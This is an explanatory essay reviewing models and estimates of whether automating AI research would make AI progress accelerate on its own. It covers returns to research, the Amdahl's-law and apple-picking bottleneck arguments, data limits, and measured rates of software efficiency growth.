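The table shows which parameters matter most by moving each one to the ends of its range while keeping the others at their medians. With every parameter at its median, the model's rule gives about 4.4 years' worth of progress in the first year after full automation. The table treats the median limit of 11 orders of magnitude as 88 doublings of software, because the model equates each order of magnitude with a year of overall progress and assumes software doubles every three months.

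| Parameter | Range | First-year progress at the low end | First-year progress at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to research (r_cog) | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.0 years | 11 years |
| Initial speed-up | 2 to 32 | 1.1 years | 6.7 years |
| Distance to limits | 6 to 16 orders of magnitude | 3.4 years | 5.2 years |
| Returns to parallel labour (p) | 0.15 to 0.6 | 4.3 years | 4.5 years |

The returns to research have the largest effect, and at the top of their range software reaches its ceiling within the year. The initial speed-up has the second-largest effect. In the median case it is eightfold, and the pace then rises by only about another third, peaks within five months and declines, so the year's total progress is close to what a constant eightfold pace would have produced. On its authors' central guesses, the model produces a large one-time jump followed by a brief, weak self-sustaining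 acceleration. The dramatic outcomes come from the upper half of the range for r_cog.

The small effect of p is a little misleading, because the model holds p constant however large the workforce becomes. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* disputes this assumption, which is standard in growth models. Extra researchers help only if the work can be split into useful tasks that they can do at the same time, and if the results can then be combined. In the median run, software doubles about 35 times in the first year, equivalent to multiplying the workforce by more than ten billion. Nobody has evidence about how research behaves on that scale. Epoch AI still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion eventually.

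Davidson and Houlden tried two variants of their own. In one, AI must use part of each software gain to shorten its training runs, so retraining keeps up with the faster pace. This hardly changes the results. In the other, AI speeds up research gradually for five years before full automation, which is closer to what seems to be happening now. The chance of fitting ten years of progress into one then rises to 32 per cent. They attribute the increase to more generous values for r_cog and for the distance to the limits, because the simulation starts earlier, when software has more room to improve.

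### The objection that the limits are guesswork

Readers objected that the range for the limits is too narrow. They asked why a fundamentally better learning algorithm should yield a gain of 3 to 30 times rather than 300 or 3 million. Known physical limits barely constrain the answer. Some readers also worried that a simulation built on such guesses looks more rigorous than it is.

Davidson largely conceded the point about the range. He had asked people with relevant expertise to guess how large the gains might be, and he accepted that the true uncertainty is probably greater than the model allows, with more chance of a very dramatic explosion. But he did not accept that the estimate contains no evidence. Ten orders of magnitude is a large gain by historical standards, and he thinks there is a good chance that r_cog would fall below 1 somewhere along the way, even if the ceiling is distant.

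A wider range would mostly affect the extreme outcomes. As the table shows, moving the limit from 6 to 16 orders of magnitude adds less than two years' worth of progress when r_cog is at its median. But the 18 per cent figure depends on where the ceiling is, because ten years' worth of progress can't fit below a ceiling only six years' worth away. The objection also barely affects the threshold, because whether progress accelerates just after full automation depends on the value of r_cog at that moment. A more distant ceiling only makes r_cog fall more slowly afterwards.

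### From the 2023 model to several loops at once

Davidson's compute-centric model of 2023 covered more of the economy than the 2025 model, but in less detail. It included spending on chips, research into better hardware and the gradual automation of work. Its median takeoff, from AI that could do a fifth of all cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them, lasted about three years. *The AI explosion might never happen* quotes his guess from that period that an acceleration driven by software alone would last for two to three orders of magnitude, if it happened at all. The 2025 model, which examines software more closely but leaves out hardware, allows for a longer acceleration. When r_cog starts above 1, its median is about 1.9, and progress then accelerates for roughly 5 of the 11 orders of magnitude.

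In practice, companies would keep buying chips, and AI would help design and make them. According to Davidson and colleagues, current chip technology could become about 200 times more energy-efficient, and entirely new designs might improve on today's by a factor of a million or more. Chip production could grow another 100,000-fold using solar energy captured on Earth.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) adds these loops back. In its model, progress in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth accelerates if the combined feedback outweighs diminishing returns, which can happen even if no single loop is strong enough alone.

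A simplified case with two sectors, software and chips, shows how. Four numbers describe it:

- a is the further percentage gain in software that a 1 per cent gain in software eventually makes possible (φ·r in the growth equation).
- d is the same thing for chips.
- b is the gain in software that a 1 per cent gain in chips makes possible.
- c is the gain in chips that a 1 per cent gain in software makes possible.

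If a and d are both below 1, neither sector can sustain acceleration by itself. Together they can, provided that

b · c > (1 − a)(1 − d)

With the illustrative values a = 0.8, d = 0.3, b = 0.5 and c = 0.4, a 1 per cent improvement in software leads to a further 0.8 per cent, then 0.64 per cent and so on, for a total of 5 per cent. That 5 per cent gain improves chips by 2 per cent, which feedback within the chip sector raises to about 2.9 per cent. Better chips then improve software by a further 1.4 per cent. Because this is more than the initial 1 per cent, the next round will be larger.

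The result is sensitive to the links between the sectors. If c is 0.2, because AI helps less with chip design, the same circuit returns only 0.7 per cent and each round is smaller than the last. The wider economy can reverse this. Suppose better chips raise output, and companies spend enough of the extra income on chip research to raise d from 0.3 to 0.6. The circuit now returns 1.25 per cent, and growth accelerates again, although AI is no better at research than before.

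In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research but only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. Growth then becomes infinite within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if the automation of tasks advances quickly enough, but that is a substantial condition. The simulation supports a different claim from the one about software alone, because its threshold depends on growing hardware and a growing economy. That threshold is easier to reach, but crossing it would not amount to self-sustaining acceleration on fixed chips. It would probably also take longer, because part of the feedback has to pass through factories.

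## The view that bottlenecks and diminishing returns will keep the feedback weak

Most sceptics accept that AI already helps to improve AI, but they doubt that it helps enough to keep progress speeding up. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam estimates that the feedback would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology. He also says he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

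In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) lists Naam's main reasons. AI can automate only short pieces of the research process. Each gain in capability should produce a smaller speed-up than the last, and faster progress takes exponentially more compute and money. Naam also saw no sign that AI progress was accelerating.

That last reason has not held up. Naam published in September 2026, and in November METR found that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled within a year. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, economists who also doubt that an explosion is likely, accept that progress has accelerated. According to Smith's summary, they argue that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. But semiconductor research also grew more expensive while r was far above 1, so rising costs are evidence against a threshold only if they have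 risen faster than the results.

### The size of the shortfall

Naam's chart of the feedback's strength refers to the model by Cunningham and colleagues, who find a smaller shortfall than Naam does. They multiply three numbers. The first is r, which they set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling every year. The second is the proportional rise in research effort from each additional ECI point. The third is the number of ECI points gained when the natural logarithm of A rises by one, which they put at 6.5. The feedback sustains itself if the product is above 1, so each ECI point must raise research effort by more than about 15 per cent (1 divided by 6.5).

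They then estimate how much AI has contributed. Studies from early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread over the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, that is about 9 per cent per point. The table applies the same calculation to other values.

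| Rise in research effort over 16 ECI points | Rise per point | Strength of feedback (threshold = 1) | How many times stronger it must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 1.6% | 0.11 | 9.4 |
| 1.6-fold | 2.9% | 0.19 | 5.2 |
| 2-fold | 4.3% | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 4-fold | 8.7% | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| 12-fold | 15.5% | 1.01 | already there |

If the other values are right, Naam's shortfall of 5 to 10 times means that AI had raised research effort by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.6. That is plausible, because Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it covers only the human part of research effort. If compute counts for half, as Cotra assumes, a fourfold labour uplift only doubles research effort.

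The calculation's weakness is that it averages over the whole period. Suppose AI raised research effort by a fifth over the first 8 points and supplied the rest of a fourfold gain over the last 8. The average is still 9 per cent, but the recent rate is about 15 per cent, almost exactly at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the contribution per point is rising, and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a research note from METR (2026), two of them describe the calibration as very loose and as a first draft. They also list bottlenecks that could make an acceleration fizzle out, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

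### Amdahl's law and weak links

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, explains how feedback could stay weak even if AI became extremely good at most research tasks. Suppose that people must still do a share h of the work at their old speed, while AI does the rest k times as fast. The whole job then speeds up by

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

If a tenth of the time spent on a job goes to work that AI can't speed up, the job can get at most ten times faster, even if AI does everything else instantly.

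| Share that people still do (h) | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 91 | 1,000 |

AI that works ten times as fast as people can deliver at most a tenfold gain, however much it automates. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, likewise finds that automating more tasks cannot replace greater efficiency on the tasks already automated. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, adds a third factor, the strength of the bottlenecks. Amdahl's law assumes the strictest kind of bottleneck, in which every part of the job is necessary and no part can replace another.

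Economists call the slow parts weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) observes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He argues that economic growth will accelerate only after automation has removed the vast majority of these links. Software makes up about 2 per cent of American output. By the arithmetic in the table, unlimited free software would multiply output by 1/0.98, an increase of about 2 per cent.

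Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, build weak links into a model of the American economy. Their results are modest. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites 4 per cent more output by 2040 and a growth explosion that might become detectable after 2100. The blogger at Bayesian Investor (2026) objects that automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti consider. Their fastest scenario has growth rising to 13 per cent by 2040, while the blogger expects at least 30 per cent.

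This disagreement has little bearing on the feedback loop inside AI companies, because research on AI software consists mostly of thinking and computing, while an economy also has to grow food and build houses. Cunningham and colleagues show that algorithmic efficiency could accelerate while the broader abilities that raise economic output improve slowly, because only the narrow abilities that help to improve algorithms have to feed back into the loop. A weak link inside AI research would stop this acceleration, unlike one in nursing or construction.

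The AI researcher Nathan Lambert describes several of the latter kind in *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay in Interconnects. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test text. The best researchers combine many ideas and make them work at large scale, which Lambert considers a very different skill. In post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant, he thinks over 90 per cent of the challenge is getting the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance.

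Lambert also doubts that large numbers of agents will help as much as people hope. A researcher gains a lot from running three or four agents on different parts of a problem. Some people can keep 30 or 40 busy, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Lambert expects AI managers to have the same difficulty, because copies of similar models come up with similar solutions. Naam shares these doubts in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026). Lambert calls the result lossy self-improvement, meaning that AI does improve AI, but friction grows as companies add agents and compute. He predicted a trend closer to a straight line than to an exponential. Anthropic's doubled pace has so far contradicted that prediction.

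The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that the bottleneck is the work between tasks. Once people understand a task well enough to specify it, they can hand it to AI, but they still have to connect the pieces, which is essential and hard to formalise. He points to software engineering, where AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they ship products only moderately faster and the benefit to users is unclear.

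Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, replies that AI research offers plenty of results a computer can check. A company can measure how well a model predicts unseen text, or how quickly it masters a video game it has never played. Improvements also tend to carry over from one measure to another. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it also works for generating text and images. Patel's example is good evidence that strong ideas generalise, but since people invented the transformer, it doesn't show that AI agents working on one score would find such ideas.

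### How fast the last tenth would have to shrink

Amdahl's law limits the speedup to tenfold only while people must do a tenth of the work. If AI learns to do half of that tenth, the limit rises to twentyfold. The bottleneck argument therefore fails if the human share of the work, h, falls fast enough, and the growth equation gives the required rate.

Suppose that AI does its part instantly and the number of human researchers is fixed. Research effort is then proportional to 1/h. Since progress accelerates only when φ·r is above 1, effort must rise by more than 1/r per cent for every 1 per cent gain in A. So each time A doubles, h must shrink by a factor of more than

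2^(1/r)

| Returns to research (r) | Share of its previous level that h must fall below at each doubling of A | Level that h, starting at 10%, must be below after five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 37% | 0.07% |
| 1 | 50% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 71% | 1.8% |

At the rate of progress since 2019, A doubles about every nine months. If r is 1 and the staff is fixed, people's share of the work must halve every nine months to keep progress steady. In that case, progress speeds up only if the share falls faster.

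If h starts at 10 per cent and falls by one percentage point with each doubling of A, it will miss this target for a long time and then overshoot it. The first step, from 10 per cent to 9, shrinks h by a factor of only 1.1, and h does not halve until it falls from 2 per cent to 1. The feedback would be weak for eight doublings, as the sceptics expect, and become strong only at the end. Several years of weak feedback would therefore be poor evidence that it will stay weak.

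The argument holds if some part of the work never shrinks. If h stalls at 1 per cent, research speeds up by at most a hundredfold, and progress then slows as ideas get harder to find. Human judgement is a weak candidate for that part, since AI may acquire it. Waiting for experiments to finish is a stronger candidate, because they take time to run on chips however skilled the researcher is, although better thinking might reduce the number needed.

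### The apple-picking model

Amdahl's law assumes that AI can keep doing its share of the work for as long as research continues. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, assume instead that each generation of AI soon runs out of improvements it can find.

In their model, the possible improvements to an algorithm are apples on a tree. People can reach every apple. A robot picks faster for the same money but reaches only the lowest share, q. If x_H and x_A are the sums spent on people and robots, and v_H and v_A are the rates at which they find apples, then

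share of apples left = q · e^(−v_H·x_H − v_A·x_A) + (1 − q) · e^(−v_H·x_H)

The first term is the low apples, which both can pick, and the second is the high ones, which only people can.

Suppose a company wants to find 100 apples on a tree, and its robot can reach half of them. A million dollars spent on people would find 63 apples, and the robot finds the apples within its reach ten times as fast per dollar. The company does best to use only the robot at first, which finds 44 apples for about $220,000, compared with roughly $590,000 for people to find as many. After that, even unlimited spending on the robot would find fewer than six more. The company then does better to go back to people, who find the same fraction of the remaining apples per dollar as they did before the robot came.

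Using evidence up to March 2026, Cunningham and Shetty estimate that agents could add the equivalent of one week to one month of professional work to a well-studied problem. Running the agent a second time would not add the same amount, so progress would jump when a better model appeared and then return to its old rate.

Their main example is a public contest to train a model to a fixed level of GPT-2 performance as quickly as possible. Over 77 records, the time fell from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. Muon, a new optimiser devised by people, cut the time by 21 per cent, while two of the contributions from AI systems cut it by about 1.2 and 0.9 per cent. In a separate experiment, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work on a similar training program for two days. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, for an improvement of 11 per cent. Karpathy had missed all of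 them when he tuned the program by hand, but he did not consider them groundbreaking.

To tell this model from lasting acceleration, a company would have to keep using one version of its AI on the same problem and measure progress after the first burst of improvements. If a month of human work then brings the same proportional gain as it did before the AI arrived, the AI provided only a one-time boost. If each month of work still brings a larger gain than it did before the AI, the AI has made researchers lastingly more productive.

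A company's overall rate of progress can't show whether AI has caused a lasting increase in pace or a series of closely spaced jumps. Cunningham and Shetty expect progress to look smooth even if their model is right, because new AI models arrive every few months and each human discovery can put more improvements within an agent's reach. Anthropic's doubled pace fits both explanations equally well.

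The model does not rule out a threshold either. Better algorithms make the next AI system more capable, and if enough further improvements are just beyond the current system's ability, each generation improves the next by more than the one before. In terms of METR's time horizon, progress sustains itself if each doubling lets agents find enough improvements to more than double the horizon again in the next generation. The test is whether the gains that AI makes without human help grow or shrink from one generation to the next.

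AI can now solve harder problems than it once could. Cunningham and Shetty quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who said that AI was very good at solving the easiest of a long list of open problems. Patel, quoted by Smith, writes that by the autumn AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Nobody knows whether the harder improvements to AI training are as plentiful as the easier ones were.

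### Data, power, money and public opposition

Self-sustaining acceleration needs no new chips, so local opposition to new data centres, or a shortage of power or money for them, cannot directly prevent it, though these limits are real. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that cancellations over three years totalled $85 billion. They also consider the possibility that the economy will grow too slowly to pay for ever larger investments in AI.

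Such limits mainly affect when AI crosses the threshold. If software supplies between half and two thirds of progress, as Cotra assumes, a halt in hardware growth would remove the remaining third to half, and AI would take longer to become good enough to cross. The limits matter much more to the wider feedback that Davidson and colleagues describe, which runs through chip production and the economy.

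A freeze on hardware could also stop the software loop, because some better methods may help only on bigger computers. Research by Hans Gundlach and others suggests that algorithms for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, have improved faster for large models than for small ones, by about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and 1.5-fold at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula in which capability equals min(A, T) · T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it further does nothing until T increases. They also offer a more hopeful explanation, that researchers may have looked for methods that suit large models because they expected to have more compute every year. In that case, they would look for other methods if compute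 stopped growing.

Data can limit the feedback loop even if companies build more data centres. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes the optimists' view that automated researchers would create synthetic data and practice environments for the next generation of AI within months. Critics reply that most of the work is in producing good data and good ways of scoring it. Patel agrees that data is a large part of progress. He and a student, Jerry Han, compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the improvement in pretraining than better designs did. Most of the gain from better data came from filtering text more carefully and generating synthetic text. This is ordinary work for AI researchers, so AI might take it over.

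That answer is reasonable for the past, though Cunningham and colleagues suspect that filtering gives only a one-time boost. They are more hopeful about data for post-training, where AI might design the practice problems. The loop needs only enough data to keep making AI better at AI research, so a lack of data from hospitals or courtrooms could leave AI weak in those fields without slowing the loop.

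Lambert adds that the need to decide which projects get chips is a limit even if the stock of chips never changes. He expects people to keep making that decision when an experiment uses billions of dollars' worth of equipment, though he admits that the resulting friction isn't very large.

### Past feedback loops and the S-curve

*The AI explosion might never happen* makes the broadest argument from history. The Earth still exists in its present form, so every recursive process in billions of years must have reached some limit before running completely out of control. Such growth follows an S-curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then levelling off. Lambert warns that the bottom of such a curve always feels like an exponential.

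History gives good reason to expect a limit, and Cotra, Davidson and Houlden all accept one. But a process can accelerate for a long time before it levels off, as the human population did. The amount of progress before that point is what matters for a threshold, and the early part of the curve contains almost no information about it.

Suppose the growth rate of A is proportional to A^0.2 · (1 − A/K), where A starts at 1, A^0.2 represents feedback, and K is the ceiling on A. If K is 100, the growth rate rises by about half and peaks when A reaches 17. If K is a million, the growth rate rises about ninefold and peaks when A is close to 170,000. Yet the first doubling of A raises the growth rate by 14 per cent in the first case and 15 per cent in the second, a difference far too small to measure.

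Even if the ceiling were known, the point where acceleration ends would still be uncertain. With K at a million, the feedback in this example outweighs the limit for about 17 of the 20 doublings. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, acceleration ends a sixth of the way to the ceiling, which would be between three and four doublings out of 20. Past technologies offer no rule for predicting which pattern AI will follow, since each had its own limits.

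A field can also keep advancing even if each of its methods follows an S-curve and levels off, as long as someone finds the next method in time. In Lambert's account, larger models drove progress in 2023, and by 2025 companies had added reasoning models, which use more computing on each answer. He attributes the current gains to improvements in the whole process of building AI, along with still more training compute. Lambert doubts that agents will find the next method, because he expects them to be excellent at refining existing methods but much less good at inventing new kinds of AI.

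## Does each gain in AI repay the research it costs?

Much of the disagreement between optimists and sceptics is over r, the returns to research. Davidson and Houlden's central values imply r = 2.4, whereas Cunningham and colleagues used r = 1 when they estimated how far the feedback falls short of sustaining itself. In the simplest model of full automation, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Researchers can't observe r directly, so they infer it from past progress, and their estimates depend heavily on what they choose to measure.

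### Dividing one growth rate by another

The usual method divides the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort:

r = g_A / g_R

Economists use the same ratio for whole economies. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) applies it to the United States from 1948 to 2014. Productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year and research inputs by 5.15 per cent, so r was about 0.27. Percentages are inconvenient for growth as fast as AI's, so researchers use log points, the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. A threefold gain in a year is 1.1 log points, and a tenfold gain is 2.3.

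The ratio equals r only when both growth rates are roughly steady, because efficiency responds to a change in effort with a long delay. Suppose that r is 1, with λ and β both 0.5, and that research effort has been growing by 0.4 log points a year when its growth suddenly jumps to 0.86. Efficiency growth then rises gradually from 0.4 towards 0.86, averaging 0.53 log points a year over the first three years. Dividing 0.53 by 0.86 gives an estimate of 0.62 for r, which would wrongly imply that the feedback must die out.

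Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress has been smooth enough for the ratio to serve as a benchmark. They don't expect it to hold once AI starts to speed up its own development, which is when people will most want to know r.

When growth is steady, researchers can estimate the ratio of λ to β but not either exponent separately, although the pace of any acceleration depends on both. In the American data, research inputs and productivity rose so closely together that Erdil and colleagues consider 67 years of figures worth about three independent observations for separating the exponents. By the usual test of significance, they could not even rule out that research had no effect on productivity, whereas an estimate of r assumes that the measured effort caused the measured progress.

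### What the published estimates measure

The best data on software come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers estimate how many points each update adds to its Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength. They also know how much the rating rises with more computing time, so Erdil and colleagues could convert rating points into efficiency, with about 99 points equal to a doubling. They measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* reports an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

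No such record exists for AI. Ho and Whitfill measured effort by the number of papers published in a field and output by an average rate of software progress. This gave them only one growth rate per field, effectively a single data point, with which to narrow a wide starting range of possible values for r. Eth and Davidson compared how quickly software doubled in several fields with how quickly the inputs grew. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Tadepalli, presents these estimates alongside one of its own.

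| Estimate | Measure of research effort | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess (Erdil and colleagues) | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | Published papers | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | Published papers | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Several fields of software (Eth and Davidson) | Growth of research inputs | none given | 1 to 4 |
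| AI at a fixed level of performance (Tadepalli) | Staff at leading AI companies | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Tadepalli also lists Davidson and Houlden's figure of 1.2, which comes from computer vision. This is their r_cog, which already includes a deduction for fixed compute, so it is not quite comparable with the other figures.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* estimates that AI progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half of full automation. This assumes that r stays at Ho and Whitfill's central values, which run from 1.2 to 1.9 across three fields, and that no other bottleneck appears. At the chess value of 0.83, progress would slow down from the start.

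Epoch AI gives the chess estimate more weight than its own estimates for computer vision and other software because the chess data are much better. But even good data on chess may be a poor guide to AI. Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020 when its developers added a neural network, a technique that drew heavily on research outside computer chess. Measuring research effort by the number of Stockfish tests leaves out that research. The higher estimates use papers as a cruder measure of effort, but those papers are about AI.

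### How fast AI software improves

Small differences in the measured rate of software progress can reverse the answer. According to Tadepalli, the number of staff at the leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year, or 0.86 log points. The table divides several rates of efficiency growth by 0.86 and, separately, by 1.15, which is the growth in research effort when the compute used in experiments is also counted.

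| Yearly gain in efficiency | r, counting staff only | r, counting staff and experiment compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | 1.3 | 0.96 |
| 10-fold | 2.7 | 2.0 |

For r to reach 1, efficiency has to grow 2.4-fold a year if staff is the only research input counted, and 3.2-fold if experiment compute is counted too. The most widely used estimate of its growth, threefold a year, lies between the two.

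Other estimates are far higher. In February 2026 Anson Ho of Epoch AI collected the published rates for training. Two studies found threefold gains a year, and another found about 16-fold. A fourth found 6-, 10- or 20-fold, depending on how the same kind of data was analysed. Ho's best guess, which includes post-training, is tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate lies between twofold and fiftyfold. Dividing that range by staff growth gives an r between 0.8 and 4.5.

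The estimates vary partly because researchers have very few models to compare. A common method is to track how the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls over time. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve more than 200 million times in a year. Ho sets such results aside as outliers, but they make him trust the method less.

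The alternative is to fit a statistical model to many AI systems at once, which requires assumptions about how progress works. One of Ho's own papers assumed that every company had equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill pointed out that this is false, and that the true growth rate could be as low as a ninth of the paper's estimate.

The studies also measure different kinds of progress. Some cover only pretraining, while others include part of the gain from post-training. Companies publish too little about post-training compute for anyone to measure the whole gain. All the studies rely on benchmarks, and companies can tune a model to do well on them without making it equally good at real work.

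Tadepalli gives half the weight in his average to the falling cost of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science, because the feedback loop depends on the cost of *running* AI researchers. Raw prices for a fixed level of performance have fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. Those figures include the effects of cheaper hardware, changes in pricing and extra training compute that companies use to make models cheap to run. Excluding the effect of cheaper hardware, the science-test estimate is 3.2-fold a year, close to the threefold estimate for training. It comes from a small number of open models over a short period.

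His other three estimates come from training and share the remaining weight equally. One of them, just 0.09 log points a year, leaves out gains that appear only at large scale. Dropping it and keeping the relative weights of the rest would raise his central r from 1.07 to about 1.26. This is consistent with his finding that the rate of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty about an explosion.

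Using Ho's tenfold figure for software progress instead of a threefold one would roughly double r. But Ho is unsure whether software improved that fast before companies began to invest heavily in post-training, and a recent rate of progress should be compared with research effort over the same period. Tadepalli acknowledges that the periods in his own ratio don't match. His main efficiency estimate covers April 2024 to November 2025, while his staff figures go back to late 2022.

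### What counts as research effort

Measuring research effort by staff alone ignores the cost of experiments. Cunningham and colleagues instead average the growth of all the inputs, weighted by each input's share of research spending. They reason that a sensible company shifts money towards whichever input yields more progress per dollar, until an extra dollar yields the same progress on any input. At that point, an input that takes two thirds of the budget also has an elasticity of two thirds.

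Ho and Whitfill applied this to OpenAI. They estimated that compute took about two thirds of research spending and grew by 1.3 log points a year, while staff grew by 0.85:

g_R = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

The table's last column uses 1.15 for the growth in research effort, which counts compute as well as staff. With that figure, threefold progress gives an r of 0.96 instead of 1.3. Compute clearly contributed to past discoveries, so 1.15 describes the growth in effort better than the staff figure does. Tadepalli prefers the staff figure because his model covers only the compute that runs AI researchers. The lower r describes the return to labour and compute that grew together, so it may not hold if AI labour multiplies and the chips for experiments do not.

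A broader count of researchers raises r. Research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector grows by about 23 per cent a year, or 0.21 log points. With threefold progress, that would put r above 5. Erdil and colleagues explain that the choice of measure matters so much in a young field because a narrow measure starts from a low base and can grow far faster than a broad one. Companies also borrow ideas from outside researchers. Language models, for example, use residual connections, a design feature inspired by work in computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore suspect that leaving out academic research makes r look too low. But a value above 5 is hard to believe, because the broad count treats a researcher at a small firm as equal to one with a leading company's chips.

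Research effort, the denominator of r, should now also include AI's own work. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, a rate of 9.2 log points a year. If this work accounted for an average of 5 per cent of research spending, it would raise the growth of effort from 1.15 to about 1.55 log points a year, and threefold progress a year would imply an r of 0.7. Cunningham and colleagues left AI's work out because the spending shares are unknown and the rate of efficiency growth they use predates the change.

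The same problem affects any attempt to update r with METR's findings. Cotra estimates that software at Anthropic now improves about 2.5 times as fast as before. If the old rate was threefold a year, dividing the new rate by staff growth alone gives an r of 3.2, but this assumes that AI contributed no labour. If AI also made researchers ten times as productive within that year, and compute keeps its two-thirds weight, r falls to about 1.4. Even that figure is rough, because neither growth rate was steady.

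Companies could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing how they divide research spending between people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* calls for these figures, as do Cunningham and colleagues.

### Better algorithms or better data

As Patel found for pretraining, much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better data. Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If software efficiency grew tenfold a year, the later model's software should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs don't look that different. He finds the best argument for the role of data in an essay by Beren Millidge, who observes that companies have replaced raw web pages with heavily processed and often synthetic text. Companies also spend heavily on data.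 Epoch AI estimates that one supplier, Surge AI, has revenue of over a billion dollars.

If companies bought this progress from outside suppliers, the usual ratio overstates what their researchers contributed, because it includes gains that came from buying data. Suppose efficiency triples each year and purchased data accounts for half of that growth, measured in logs. Research then accounts for only a 1.7-fold gain, and r, counting only staff, falls from 1.3 to 0.64.

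Distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one, distorts the figures in another way. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities and used 3 per cent of its training compute. Most estimates count only the small model's compute, so this looks like a gain of more than thirtyfold. Distillation helps the feedback loop because a company can run more AI researchers on the same chips, but it doesn't by itself give the company a more capable model than the one it started with.

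But if AI can take over the work of improving data, the gains from data belong in the numerator and spending on data in the denominator. The effect on r depends on how fast that spending has grown, which the companies don't disclose.

The size of data's contribution is also unclear. Some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress. Ho and his co-authors once attributed most of the gain in language models to more efficient use of data, but small changes to their calculation sometimes reversed the result.

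The objection is strongest for data that only people or the physical world can supply. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even today's rate of progress. It adds that people may struggle to write useful demonstrations for AI that surpasses them. Ho, however, thinks it possible that better practice environments alone could drive an intelligence explosion.

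### Whether past returns will carry over

Even a perfect measurement of r would describe research done by people. Charles Jones designed the equation for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year. Davidson and Houlden's simulation begins with an immediate 900-fold increase in research labour, equal to nearly eight years of staff growth at 0.86 log points a year. Ho and Whitfill object that because the equation sets no limit on parallel work, it predicts unlimited progress in five minutes given enough researchers.

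The equation also implies that adding researchers can make up for a lack of ability. Tadepalli points out that, by this logic, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Ho and Whitfill similarly doubt that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would change the world much.

These flaws don't all make r too high. If a more able researcher contributes far more than several ordinary ones, AIs that become more intelligent as well as more numerous could bring higher returns than human researchers have. But intelligence has probably grown more slowly than effective compute, so r would be lower if output were measured by intelligence. Ho and Whitfill don't know which effect is larger.

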